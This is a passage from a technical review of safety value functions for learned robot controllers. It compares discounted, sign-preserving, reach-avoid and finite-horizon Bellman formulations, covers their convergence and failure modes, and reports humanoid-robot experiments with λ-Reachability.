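| 0.5 | 0 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 229 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 298 |

A filter that takes over when V falls to zero therefore allows a discounted failure probability of up to one half. SQRL's usual thresholds are much stricter, so any difference between the two methods at their usual settings would partly reflect the difference in thresholds.

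If the dynamics are deterministic and P is exact, P is zero in the safe set and positive in the unsafe set, so any sufficiently small threshold would separate them. But P is only 0.007 when failure is 500 steps away, and a neural network can easily make an error that large. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared learned critics with the true safety value for an object with a position, a speed and limited acceleration. SQRL found most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

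### What graded margins change

A graded margin measures how bad a failure is. If the margin has only two values, the undiscounted safety value is −1 for every action once a collision is certain, so it doesn't favor a light bump over a heavy crash. Discounting favors delaying the collision, but not softening it. With a graded margin, the policy can choose the mildest failure available. The margin also changes as the robot approaches an obstacle, so the critic can learn from a near miss.

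The drawback is that large margins can outweigh a later failure, as with the car braking 8 m from the wall. With distance as the margin, the car's discounted value is negative only for γ above about 0.83. With a margin of ±1, the value is 1 − 2γ², which is negative for any γ above 0.71.

Random outcomes also cause a problem. When the equation averages over next states, as it does in Nakamura and colleagues' version for world models with random transitions, a positive graded value doesn't guarantee that failure is unlikely. Suppose a robot has a margin of 10, and its next action has a 90% chance of keeping the margin at 10 forever and a 10% chance of causing a permanent failure with a margin of −1. The average value of the next state is 8.9, which looks very safe. With a two-valued margin (1 for safe, −1 for failure), the average is 0.8, which converts back to a 10% risk of failure.

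A learned margin may do little more than separate safe observations from failures. Nakamura and colleagues train their classifier to score safe observations at least δ, a positive number, and failures at most −δ. This rule doesn't require the score to reflect distance from failure. If the scores were exactly δ and −δ, the safety value would be δ(1 − 2P), where P is the probability of failure, and the filter would be a failure-probability critic on another scale.

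### Putting a safety value in the constraint

A safety value can also take the place of the cost sum in a constrained problem. Yu and colleagues train a single policy to maximise reward while keeping its own safety value non-negative from every starting state where that is possible. The value follows the policy's actions instead of the safest ones, so (without discounting) it satisfies

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), V(next state under the policy)}

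Unlike a filter, this method doesn't need a separate safety policy to take over. It also replaces the single multiplier λ with a neural network that learns a multiplier λ(s) for each state. Where the policy can stay safe, λ(s) settles at a finite value. Where failure is unavoidable, λ(s) rises to a preset cap, so the reward hardly matters and the policy is optimized almost entirely to make the failure less severe.

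In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its altitude limits. The method learned to track the circle closely without violating the limits, while a policy that constrained summed costs earned more reward but violated them. Yu and colleagues estimate the safety value with the discounted equation to make learning converge, so their constraint can also give too little weight to distant failures.

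Ganai, Gong and their co-authors combine a failure probability with a cost sum in a method called RESPO. They train a network for the discounted failure probability, p, and use it to weight two goals:

(1−p) × (reward sum − λ × cost sum) − p × cost sum

Where failure is unlikely, the policy is trained mainly to maximise reward under a cost budget of zero, but where failure is nearly certain, it is trained to keep the total cost low. The network for p learns more slowly than the policy, so that its estimates reflect the safest behaviour found so far and not just the policy's current behaviour. In a task where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. The comparison somewhat favours RESPO because it counts accumulated violations, which RESPO is designed to minimise and the safety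 value doesn't measure.

### When a sum is the better measure

Ganai and colleagues chose a cost sum because the safety value depends only on the worst moment. If a policy reduces its smaller violations but not the largest one ahead, its safety value doesn't improve, so training gets no signal that the policy is better. The safety value can even be lower for recovering than for staying unsafe. Suppose a robot that has already left the safe set can either pass through one step with a margin of −2 and then be safe forever, or stay at −1 permanently. Staying at −1 has the higher safety value. With the depth of violation as the cost and γ = 0.99, the discounted cost sum is at most 2 for recovering and 100 for staying. For deterministic systems, Ganai and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, minimising the cost sum brings the system back to the safe set whenever that is possible.

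Sums also suit harms that build up, such as radiation exposure or wear on a gearbox, with no single moment of failure. They also suit events that an operator will accept up to a limit. A few skids are acceptable for a racing car, for example, and banning them entirely might make the car needlessly slow.

Yu and colleagues point out that a safety value can also handle a budget if the state includes the remaining allowance. Suppose a motor may overheat for a total of 60 seconds over its working life. The allowance starts at 60 and drops by one for each second of overheating. If the safety margin is the remaining allowance, its lowest value is 60 minus the total overheating time. A non-negative undiscounted value then means that the controller can keep this motor within its limit, whereas a constrained Markov decision process would limit only the average overheating time over many motors.

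## Which other ways of discounting exist, and what do they preserve?

The discounted safety Bellman equation is too optimistic because it mixes each future value with the current margin, which is usually positive. Other formulas also have a unique solution, but they mix in something other than the current margin or limit the horizon instead of discounting. Some give every state the correct sign at any γ between 0 and 1, but their values can be so close to zero that a neural network can hardly distinguish a safe state from one that will fail much later.

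### Mixing in a constant

Moving the first term of the discounted equation inside the minimum gives an equivalent form:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), (1−γ) ℓ(s) + γ max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

The second ℓ(s) is the source of the optimism. Suppose we replace it with a constant, c:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), (1−γ) c + γ max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

This update is still a contraction, because (1−γ)c cancels when we compare two guesses. For a fixed sequence of margins, its solution is

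V = min over t of [ (1−γᵗ) c + γᵗ ℓₜ ]

The later a margin occurs, the closer discounting moves it to c, and the value is the lowest adjusted margin. Only c = 0 leaves the sign of every margin unchanged. If c is positive, a sufficiently distant failure ends up above zero and looks safe. If c is negative, the adjusted margins of a permanently safe path eventually fall below zero, so every state looks unsafe.

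### Minimum discounted reward

Akametalu and colleagues use a formula that amounts to setting c to L, an upper bound on the margin. They call it the minimum discounted reward. In a minimum, discounting should raise later margins so that they matter less, but multiplying a positive margin by γᵗ lowers it. They therefore subtract L from every margin so that none is positive, discount the results, take the minimum and add L back:

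V = L + min over t of γᵗ (ℓₜ − L)

In the earlier example, the margin is +1 until an unavoidable failure in k steps and −1 afterwards. If we set L = 1, the shifted margins are 0 and −2, and the value is 1 − 2γᵏ, the same as with the standard discounted equation.

However, L must be at least as large as the margin everywhere, even in places the robot won't visit. If the margin reaches 10 in some distant open space, L = 10 and the value in the example becomes the smaller of 1 and 10 − 11γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, this is negative only within about 9 steps of the failure, compared with 68 for the standard equation. The minimum discounted reward is never lower than the standard discounted value, because L is never smaller than the current margin. Capping the margin helps here too, because it allows a smaller L.

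As with the standard discounted equation, every state with a negative value is truly unsafe, and a higher threshold catches all the unsafe states. If the lowest margin on the best path always occurs within T steps, this threshold is

L (1 − γᵀ)

Akametalu and colleagues drew both boundaries for an object that had to keep its position between 0 and 4 and its speed at or below 3, with an acceleration of at most 2. They assumed that the lowest margin would occur within two seconds, which is reasonable because stopping from the highest permitted speed takes 1.5 seconds. The upper threshold is 18% of L at a discount rate of 0.1 per second and 33% at 0.2. Even with a two-second limit, the cautious boundary at the higher rate rules out every state whose value is between 0 and about a third of L.

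Starting from a good guess can also save time. For the same object on a grid with about 160 points per axis, solving a coarser grid first and starting from that solution cut the total computing time from 1.11 to 0.24 seconds. In a pursuit game with three state variables, this saved almost no time (352 seconds against 351). In the same game, reusing the solution for a less agile evader cut the time from 417 to 309 seconds.

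### Discounting that preserves the sign

With c = 0, the equation becomes

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

In the k-step example the value is −γᵏ, which is negative however far away the failure is. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, study the continuous-time version, starting from a discounted value introduced by Choi and colleagues in 2021. They prove that the update is a contraction and that its only solution also solves the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi equation. They also prove that a discrete-time version converges to this solution as the time steps shrink. Their proofs are for a controller that tries to reach a set, but they note that the same arguments work for one that tries to avoid it.

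The values contain no information about clearance, because they are never positive. If a state had a positive value, the best next state would need a value at least 1/γ times as high, and so on without limit, which is impossible because the margin is bounded. Every permanently safe state therefore has a value of 0, whether the robot is passing a wall with a centimetre to spare or standing in an empty field. If the margin is always +1 or −1, the value is −P, where P is the discounted failure probability from the previous section.

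This affects how we should define the unsafe set. El-Hajj and colleagues first define the states that can reach the target as those with V ≤ 0, and later as those with V < 0. Over a finite horizon, the two definitions differ only for borderline states. Over an infinite horizon, V is never positive, so V ≤ 0 would include every state and only V < 0 gives the correct set.

As with P, a neural network can't represent this distinction reliably, because at γ = 0.99 a failure 500 steps away has a value of only about −0.007. If a filter intervenes whenever the estimate is negative, small errors will make it block many safe states. If it intervenes only below −0.01, it will ignore any failure more than 458 steps away.

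El-Hajj and colleagues tested their method on two simulated systems. In the first, an object with limited acceleration has to reach a target, and the learned values closely match a grid solution. But the object can reach the target from every state, so there is no boundary to check. In the second, a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer, has to avoid a round obstacle. The learned boundary matches an undiscounted reference solution well. El-Hajj and colleagues present both comparisons as plots, without error values.

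In the second test, the car moves at 1 m/s and turns at up to 1 radian per second, and the obstacle has a radius of 0.5 m. A car that can't avoid the obstacle therefore hits it within about a second, or ten of the method's update steps, so the test doesn't show whether a network can get the sign right when failure is hundreds of steps away.

### Adding up a cost inside the failure set

Another way to get an exact sign is to go back to ordinary sums. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, define a travel cost, h, that is negative inside a target set and zero everywhere else. For a safety problem, the target set is the failure set, and the controller tries to keep the sum as high as possible:

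V(s) = h(s) + γ max over actions a of V(f(s, a))

This is the ordinary Bellman equation, so standard reinforcement-learning code can solve it unchanged. It is also closely related to the cost sum with a budget of zero from the previous section. Solanki and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, the value is negative exactly where the system can reach the target set and zero elsewhere. They require the set to be open, meaning it excludes its own edge, because a trajectory that only touches the set for an instant would add nothing to the total. A trajectory that enters an open set stays inside for at least a short time.

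If h is −1 in the failure set and the failure is permanent, the value in the k-step example is −γᵏ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a failure 500 steps away has a value of −0.66 instead of −0.007. It is no easier to detect, because an immediate failure now has a value of −100 instead of −1, and the distant failure is just as small relative to the full range.

The value is again exactly zero throughout the safe set. Solanki and colleagues call the zero level set "numerically degenerate" because they can't extract a boundary from it directly. To show that the method finds the right region, they overlay the boundary from a conventional minimum-over-time solution on their own values.

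They also trained a network on discounted travel costs for an object with limited acceleration and compared it with a solution computed on a 201 by 201 grid. The mean error was 0.02 and the largest was 0.10. Errors of this size could change the sign of the predicted value wherever the true value is close to zero, which includes all states from which the object takes a long time to reach the target.

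### Discounting when the robot has to reach a target

For a reach-avoid problem, let q(s) be a target margin, which is positive inside the target set and negative outside it. Without discounting, the equation is

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ q(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) } }

The robot can either count its current target margin or carry on, whichever is better, but the score can't exceed its current safety margin. A positive value means that the robot can reach the target without failing on the way. Hsu and colleagues discount this equation by mixing in the score that the robot would get if the episode stopped immediately (with the signs converted):

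V(s) = (1−γ) min{ ℓ(s), q(s) } + γ min{ ℓ(s), max{ q(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) } }

Outside the target, q is negative, so the first term lowers the value, whereas the corresponding term in the avoid-only equation raises it. The result is too cautious rather than too optimistic.

We can see this by reversing the k-step example. Suppose the safety margin is always +1, and the target margin is −1 until the robot arrives in k steps and +1 afterwards. The discounted value is then

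V = 2γᵏ − 1

which is the earlier result with the opposite sign. At γ = 0.99, a robot that needs 69 steps or more to reach the target gets a negative value, even though it can get there safely. Hsu and colleagues prove that raising γ never removes a state from the predicted set of successes, and that this set always lies inside the true one. Under mild technical conditions, it approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

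A designer could use this caution in a safety problem by choosing a target where the robot can remain safe forever. For the car in front of the wall, the target could be a full stop short of the wall. The choice matters because the reach-avoid value ignores everything after the robot arrives, so, as Hsu and colleagues note, some states count as successes even though failure is unavoidable later. The designer must also know some safe resting states in advance, which is easy for a car but harder for an aircraft.

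The theorem applies to the exact solution, not to a trained network. In the experiments by Hsu and colleagues, networks sometimes predicted success where the learned policy failed. These false-success rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a Dubins car, 20% for a simulated lunar lander, and 23.3% for a game between two cars. For the Dubins cars, the rate fell to zero when they ran the policy in a simulator and used the simulated outcome instead of the network's prediction. This check eliminates false successes by construction, but only if the simulator is accurate.

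### A continuous value that can be certified

The sign-preserving approach also works for reach-avoid problems. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, use the equation below, to which they add a worst-case disturbance:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ q(s), γ max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) } }

In the reversed example, the value is γᵏ, which is positive. States from which the robot can't reach the target safely have values of zero or below, so for every γ between 0 and 1, V > 0 holds for exactly the states from which it can. Hsu and colleagues raise γ gradually during training, which is unnecessary here.

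The values of distant outcomes are still hard to distinguish from zero, but the likely mistake here is safer. A filter that requires a value slightly above zero will reject some states from which the robot could reach the target after a long time, whereas in the avoid-only version, a threshold slightly below zero makes the filter accept states from which failure is certain. Li and colleagues found that a small γ made their learned sets too conservative.

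Their main reason for discounting is to make the value function *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that its value can change only by a limited amount per unit of distance between states. Sudden jumps are difficult for neural networks to learn. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that has one state variable, x:

next x = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d)

The controller chooses u between −1 and 1, a disturbance d lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the goal is to get x below −1 without letting it fall to −2. If x starts just below 0.5, the controller can slowly push it down to the target. If x starts at 0.5, the worst disturbance holds it in place. The undiscounted value therefore jumps from about +0.5 down to −1.5 at x = 0.5.

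With discounting, the value just below 0.5 shrinks towards zero because the journey takes so long, and the jump disappears. Li and colleagues prove that this happens whenever γ times the *Lipschitz constant* of the dynamics is less than 1. This constant is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states under the same action and disturbance. It is 1.01 in the example, so any γ below about 0.99 removes the jump. If one step could double the distance, the condition would require γ below 0.5, and a success ten steps away would have a value of less than 0.001 in the reversed k-step example.

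Li and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their experiments. They trained one policy for a small drone to overtake another drone and fly through a gate, and another for a simulated car to overtake on a highway with oncoming traffic. Training errors fell fastest when γ was low enough to guarantee continuity. On the highway task, Hsu and colleagues' discounting produced an overly small set at the same γ. The reversed example would suggest this, since 2γᵏ − 1 is negative at γ = 0.95 for any target 14 or more steps away.

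Because the trained network can still be wrong, Li and colleagues add a check after training. They simulate the learned policy from a starting state without disturbances and record its actions. They then calculate how far the system could drift from this path if it started slightly elsewhere and met the worst disturbances. After t steps, the largest possible drift is

Δₜ = Aᵗ e + (1 + A + … + Aᵗ⁻¹) B d

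Here e is the largest difference in starting state and d is now the largest disturbance. A and B are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics with respect to the state and the disturbance. Each margin can fall by at most the drift multiplied by that margin's Lipschitz constant. If, after subtracting these amounts, the target margin is positive at some step and the safety margin is positive up to and including that step, every nearby starting state is certain to succeed. The second method uses second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimisation, to calculate tighter limits. It is slower, but both methods ran in real time at 10 checks a second.

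Neither method relies on the learned value being accurate. In simulations with random disturbances, the drone policy succeeded from 88.9% of the sampled states that the learned value classified as successes, and the highway policy from 99.2%. Both policies succeeded every time from the states that passed the second check. Li and colleagues also flew a real drone from 50 certified starting states. It overtook successfully from all of them, excluding a few crashes that they attributed to low batteries and motion-tracking failures. The certificates depend on known dynamics and a correct limit on disturbances, so applying the method to a learned world model would also require a limit on the model's errors.

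### Finite horizons without discounting

Discounting is unnecessary if the calculation covers only a fixed number of steps. Let Vₙ(s) be the best achievable value of the lowest margin over the next n steps. Then

V₀(s) = ℓ(s)

Vₙ(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of Vₙ₋₁(f(s, a)) }

Grid solvers use the same recursion. Each value depends only on the one for a shorter horizon, and V₀ is known exactly, so the solution is unique even without a discount factor.

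In the k-step example, Vₙ is −1 if the failure is within n steps and +1 otherwise. With a horizon of 100 steps, a failure 60 steps away gives the full −1. The standard discounted equation gives only −0.09 at γ = 0.99, and a small network error could make that positive. But the finite-horizon value gives no warning of a failure 101 steps away. The drone in the earlier example passes its point of no return 6,000 steps before its battery runs out, so it would need a horizon of at least 6,000 steps.

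A neural network can learn all these values together if the number of remaining steps is one of its inputs. Training can follow a curriculum that starts with the margin at n = 0 and gradually lengthens the horizon, so that each new target relies on values the network has already learned. El-Hajj and colleagues include a related algorithm that first fits the network to the margin at a horizon of zero and then trains it on randomly chosen states and remaining times. Their algorithm still discounts, but because the values at horizon zero are fixed, the recursion would have a unique solution even without discounting.

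Another family of methods, which includes DeepReach by Bansal and Tomlin (2021), trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation. Hsu and colleagues explain that these methods pick random states and times, measure how far the network is from satisfying the equation, and reduce that error. This requires derivatives of the value with respect to the state, and usually a formula for the dynamics. The finite-horizon recursion uses no such derivatives, only the values of possible next states, which a simulator or a world model can supply.

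Without a contraction, the network's errors can still add up over the horizon. If fitting the values for each additional step introduces an error of up to e, the total error after n steps can reach n × e. Under the discounted equation, the corresponding bound is e/(1−γ), or 100e at γ = 0.99, however long the horizon. The finite-horizon bound reaches 100e at 100 steps and keeps growing after that.

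### Comparison

The table uses the k-step example, where k is the number of steps to failure, or to the target in the two reach-avoid rows. The last column includes the mistakes that are likely when a network can't resolve values close to zero.

| Method | Value in the example | Contraction | Correct sign | Usable margin in safe states | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discounted equation | 1 − 2γᵏ | Yes | Only as γ approaches 1 | Yes | False safe |
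| Minimum discounted reward, L = 1 | 1 − 2γᵏ | Yes | Only as γ approaches 1 | Yes | False safe, worse if L is large |
| Sign-preserving discounting | −γᵏ | Yes | Yes | No, always 0 | None in theory; either way near zero |
| Travel cost | −γᵏ/(1−γ) | Yes | Yes | No, always 0 | None in theory; either way near zero |
| Reach-avoid discounting (Hsu and colleagues) | 2γᵏ − 1 | Yes | Only as γ approaches 1 | Yes, but too low | False unsafe |
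| Sign-preserving reach-avoid (Li and colleagues) | γᵏ | Yes | Yes | Yes, but shrinks with distance to the target | None in theory; mostly false unsafe with a positive threshold |
| Finite horizon of n steps | −1 if k ≤ n, otherwise +1 | Not needed | Yes, within n steps | Yes | False safe beyond n steps |

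## Does the learning converge, and how quickly?

Learning converges to the discounted safety value if the updates are exact, or if the values are stored in a table with an entry for every state and action. The proofs don't cover neural networks, which can diverge or settle on wrong values even though the equation for that value has only one solution. Learning can also be slow. A one-step update carries information about a failure back by only one step, so a network may need a lot of training before it can predict failures many steps ahead.

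### What the proofs cover

Because the discounted update is a contraction, each exact update of all the states multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Reducing that error to a thousandth of its original size takes at most 66 updates at γ = 0.9, 688 at 0.99 and about 69,000 at 0.9999. If the estimate for a parked car is too low, its error shrinks by a factor of exactly γ with each update. Other errors disappear sooner. For example, if the program starts from V = ℓ, the value of a state k steps before an unavoidable failure is exact after k updates, whatever γ is.

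El-Hajj and colleagues note that short time steps usually make the numerical calculation more accurate but slow convergence. With a discount rate of 0.1 per second, an update with a one-second step removes at least 9.5% of the error, while one with a 0.1-second step may remove only 1%.

A robot that doesn't know its own dynamics can't update every state exactly. *Q-learning* gets round this by storing a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the safety value of taking action a in state s and acting as safely as possible afterwards. After each transition, the program moves one entry part of the way towards a target:

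Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [target − Q(s, a)]

target = (1−γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a′ of Q(next state, a′) }

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1. Hsu and colleagues proved that the reach-avoid version of this rule converges with probability 1 under three conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The program goes on trying every action in every state for ever. Random starting states and a policy that gives every action some chance are enough for this.
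- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

The third condition, on the learning rates, lets an estimate move any distance to reach the correct value, while the steps become small enough for random errors to average out. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy it, but a constant rate doesn't. The proof applies a general theorem about Q-learning, and the only property it needs from this particular equation is the contraction, so the same argument works for the pure safety equation. The proof gives no estimate of how long convergence takes.

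### From a small Bellman error to a large value error

Programs usually stop updating a value function when further updates change it very little. The *Bellman error* is the difference between the value function before and after one more update. A small Bellman error doesn't always mean the values are accurate.

Let E be the largest error in V, compared with the exact discounted solution, and let r be the largest Bellman error. Updating V once moves it by at most r and leaves it within γE of the solution. So E ≤ r + γE, which gives

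E ≤ r / (1−γ)

Akametalu and colleagues use this standard result to choose between starting guesses. In their grid experiments, they stop when no value changes by more than 0.001. The table shows how large the value error can be with a Bellman error of that size, the number of updates needed, and the longest warning in the earlier k-step example.

| γ | Updates to cut any error to 1/1,000 | Value error allowed by a Bellman error of 0.001 | Longest warning in steps |
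|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 0.1 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 1 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 69,075 | 10 | 6,931 |

Raising γ makes distant failures more visible in the value function but makes learning slower and less stable. If margins lie between −1 and 1, no estimate in that range can be wrong by more than 2, so the error bound of 10 in the last row is too loose to be useful.

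The Bellman error can be small even when the value estimate is badly wrong. Suppose a robot is standing still in a safe place with a margin of 1, so the correct value is 1, but the network gives the state a value of −1. At γ = 0.9999, the update changes this to −0.9998, so the Bellman error is only 0.0002.

The network can also overestimate safety. If a failure is already unavoidable and the network's estimate rises from −1 at the failure by 0.001 with each step back, the Bellman error never exceeds 0.001. But the estimate reaches zero 1,000 steps before the failure, where the exact discounted value is −0.81. The estimate therefore gives 1,000 steps of warning instead of the 6,931 that the exact value gives.

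The bound also requires the largest Bellman error over all states. Network training typically reduces the average squared error over a sample of states, so the training loss can be low even when errors are large in states that the sample rarely includes.

### Why a network can diverge

Unlike editing one entry in a table, changing a network's weights to correct the value of one state also changes the values of other states, which can undo the contraction.

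Suppose two states have a margin of 1. The first leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself, so both are safe for ever. A very simple network has a single weight, w, and gives the first state a value of w and the second a value of 2w. If the training data contain only transitions from the first state, each full update at γ = 0.99 sets

w ← 0.01 + 0.99 min{1, 2w}

Starting from w = −1, the weight goes to −1.97, −3.89, −7.69 and so on without limit. Starting from w = 1, it stays at 1, the correct value for the first state. The exact update would also correct the second state's value, but the network never trains on that state. Data replayed from old policies can create a similar imbalance because those policies visited some states much more often than others.

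Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a network, lacks the guarantees of the tabular method. Their learning rate for networks never drops below 0.0001, so it wouldn't satisfy the third condition if training continued forever. Jiang and colleagues describe the discounted update as a convergent framework for approximating values, but their contraction theorem applies to exact updates of the whole value function.

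A second difficulty arises when the program learns a policy, often called an actor, at the same time as the values, because the contraction proof by Rao and colleagues holds only for a fixed policy. If the policy picks the action with the highest estimated task value, a tiny change in the estimates can change its choice. For example, if two routes score 1.00 and 1.01, a change of 0.02 can switch the robot to the other route, and the safety value of its policy might jump from +1 to −1.

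Rao and colleagues make the safety values learn much faster than the task values, so that the safety values can catch up whenever the policy changes. They prove convergence for values stored in finite tables, provided that the estimates stay bounded and come close enough to those of a safe policy. The margins must also be large compared with the rewards. If rewards go up to 1, γ is 0.99 and the lowest safety value under any of the qualifying safe policies is 0.1, the designer must multiply the margins by about 1,000. Rao and colleagues warn that such a large multiplier can cause numerical instability, and in practice they tune it by hand.

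Their neural version has no such proof, but it trained stably in 11 simulated tasks with five random seeds each, and its average violation cost never exceeded 0.03. The survey by Ganai and colleagues describes similar proofs for methods that put a safety value in a constraint. In these methods, the values update fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier on the constraint slowest. The proofs guarantee only a locally optimal policy, which no small change can improve but which may be far from the safest. The survey also warns that networks can forget what they learned earlier, which makes safety hard to guarantee after limited training.

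### The bias from choosing the highest estimate

The maximum over actions adds its own error. Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of −0.1, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about +0.21, so the state will usually look safe. Bootstrapping then passes this overestimate on to earlier states. The minimum with ℓ(s) keeps the target from rising above the current margin, but that margin is often positive even when failure is unavoidable.

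Hsu and colleagues use double Q-learning, a common remedy for overestimated values in which one network picks the action and a slowly updated copy of it supplies the value. When the first network overestimates an action's value by chance, the copy is less likely to overestimate it too, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

The minimum over time has the opposite effect, because random errors inside a minimum pull the result down. Chen and colleagues evaluate fixed policies, so they have no maximum over actions and worry mainly about false alarms spreading backwards. They train two networks and use the safer estimate in each target. A program that chooses its own actions would normally use the less safe estimate, because its main risk is overestimating safety.

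### Raising γ during training

A common compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it gradually. Hsu and colleagues raised it from 0.8 to 0.999999, halving the gap between γ and 1 after each twentieth of the training. When they started at 0.99 instead, convergence was "extremely slow" and the network didn't learn the values well. But in another test with the same simple moving particle, they kept γ at 0.9999 throughout and still learned a policy that usually reached the target safely.

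This schedule should work for a pure safety problem because the exact discounted value always lies between the true safety value and the current margin ℓ. Repeating even the plain update from any function in this range leads to the true value, because the result is never below the true value and never above what the update would give from V = ℓ. Each stage therefore gives the next one a starting point in this range. A network's errors can push some values below the range, and the updates correct them more and more slowly as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999999, a Bellman error of 0.001 allows a value error of 1,000.

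### Why warnings spread slowly

However high γ is, the one-step target for a state depends only on that state's margin and the estimated value of the next state. When a robot first falls, only the state just before the fall gets a new target that reflects it. The state before that gets one only after the program has updated its successor's value, and so on. Predicting a fall 100 steps ahead therefore requires a chain of 100 successful updates, each of which can add error.

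Training can bypass this chain by using the lowest margin in the whole recording as the target. The recording must then continue until the outcome is clear, and in a random environment the targets vary a lot from one run to the next. λ-Reachability falls between these two approaches and resembles TD(λ), a standard technique for sums of rewards.

### How λ-Reachability works

For each training state, the method draws a random number of steps, n. The probability that n equals k is (1−λ)λᵏ⁻¹, so the average length is 1/(1−λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99 and 2 steps at λ = 0.5. The program then builds a target as follows, with the signs converted:

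1. It finds the lowest margin in the recording from the current state through the next n − 1 steps.
2. With probability δⁿ, it also looks up the network's estimate for the state n steps ahead and takes the smaller of the two numbers.
3. Otherwise, it ignores the network's estimate and uses the lowest recorded margin alone.

The parameter λ controls how much of the recording the target includes, and δ controls how often the target relies on the network's own estimate. In the standard equation, γ alone controls both.

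The proof that the update is a contraction is short. For a given n, two guesses at V can produce different targets only if the program uses the estimate at the end, which happens with probability δⁿ. The minimum can't widen the difference. The contraction factor is therefore the average of δⁿ, which works out as

(1−λ)δ / (1−λδ)

At λ = δ = 0.99, the contraction factor is about 0.50. Ten exact updates would cut any error to less than a thousandth of its size, while the standard equation at γ = 0.99 could take up to 688. A Bellman error of 0.001 would allow a value error of 0.002, compared with 0.1 for the standard equation.

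Chen and colleagues also prove that the solution approaches the policy's true, undiscounted safety value as λ approaches 1, even with δ fixed. The solution is never lower than the true value, so any error overstates safety, as with ordinary discounting. It is also never higher than the average of the lowest margins over the random stretches, and that average falls to the true value as the stretches get longer.

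In the earlier example, with a margin of +1 until a failure in k steps and −1 afterwards, setting λ = δ gives a value of

V = 1 − 2λᵏ (1 + (1−λ)k)

At 0.99, this is negative up to 166 steps before the failure, compared with 69 steps for the standard equation. Raising λ to 0.999 while leaving δ at 0.99 extends the warning to about 800 steps and lowers the contraction factor to 0.09. Better accuracy no longer means slower convergence, at least with exact updates and unlimited recordings. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues limit n to 200 steps or the end of the recording, whichever comes first, which they note can bias the result.

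Longer targets also tie the values more closely to the policy that made the recording. If an old policy drove into a wall, the target will be low even if a better policy would have turned away in time. Chen and colleagues suggest also using their targets to train policies, but they test the targets only on fixed policies.

### The humanoid experiments

The Unitree G1 humanoids had three tasks: walking on flat ground, walking on slopes and stairs, and avoiding flying balls. Chen and colleagues recorded 2,048 simulated copies of the robot for 1,000 steps in each task, with random disturbances, and trained the networks on the recordings. The early-warning score is the share of the possible warning time that a network gives before a failure. The false-safe rate is the share of states leading to failure that the network classifies as safe.

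For the hardware tests, they trained new networks in simulation and applied them to recordings of a real G1 while people pushed it or threw balls at it. Each cell in the table gives the early-warning score, then the false-safe rate, both as percentages.

| Method | Flat ground, simulated | Balls, simulated | Flat ground, real | Balls, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 99.98 / 0.21 | 99.40 / 6.12 | 80.91 / 20.31 | 73.59 / 30.54 |
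| λ = 0.5 | 56.52 / 31.91 | 44.80 / 48.02 | 84.26 / 18.77 | 48.78 / 48.35 |
| λ = 0 | 26.39 / 47.42 | 23.85 / 59.63 | 74.25 / 31.80 | 41.29 / 53.99 |
| One-step discounted baseline | 22.05 / 49.31 | 22.61 / 60.47 | 62.07 / 45.21 | 13.52 / 72.20 |
| Supervised, full recordings | 99.99 / 0.09 | 99.72 / 2.05 | 84.42 / 19.92 | 79.63 / 23.21 |

The results on rough simulated ground were close to those with the balls. Neither score penalises false alarms, so a network that labelled every state unsafe would score perfectly on both. The mean squared error of the values guards against this. It was 0.09 at λ = 0.99 and 1.04 for the baseline on flat ground, but the gap was much smaller with the balls (0.13 against 0.18).

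On flat simulated ground, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.5 raised the false-safe rate from 0.21% to 17.54%, although in theory the effect of δ disappears as λ approaches 1.

The advantage was smaller on the real robot. At λ = 0.99, the network still classified as safe about a fifth of the states leading to failure on flat ground, and nearly a third with the balls. On flat ground, λ = 0.5 did slightly better than 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that values trained on long stretches depend on a predictable future, which noisy readings from the robot's own sensors don't provide. A ball tracked by motion-capture cameras follows a smoother path, and longer stretches helped a great deal in that case. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing λ so that the average stretch matches the usual time to failure.

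### Was it a fair test of one-step learning?

The simulated comparison shows that long targets speed up learning. λ-Reachability loses almost all its advantage at λ = 0, so the method's two networks and other details can't explain most of the gain.

But the test gave one-step learning very little time. Training lasted 2,000 steps, and the targets used a slow copy of the network that moved 5% of the way towards the current network every ten steps. Those 200 updates could carry a warning back only about ten steps, unless the network generalised from similar states. All the networks also initially rated every state as very safe, so a state that no warning had reached would count as a false safe. The results don't show how well one-step learning would do with much longer training.

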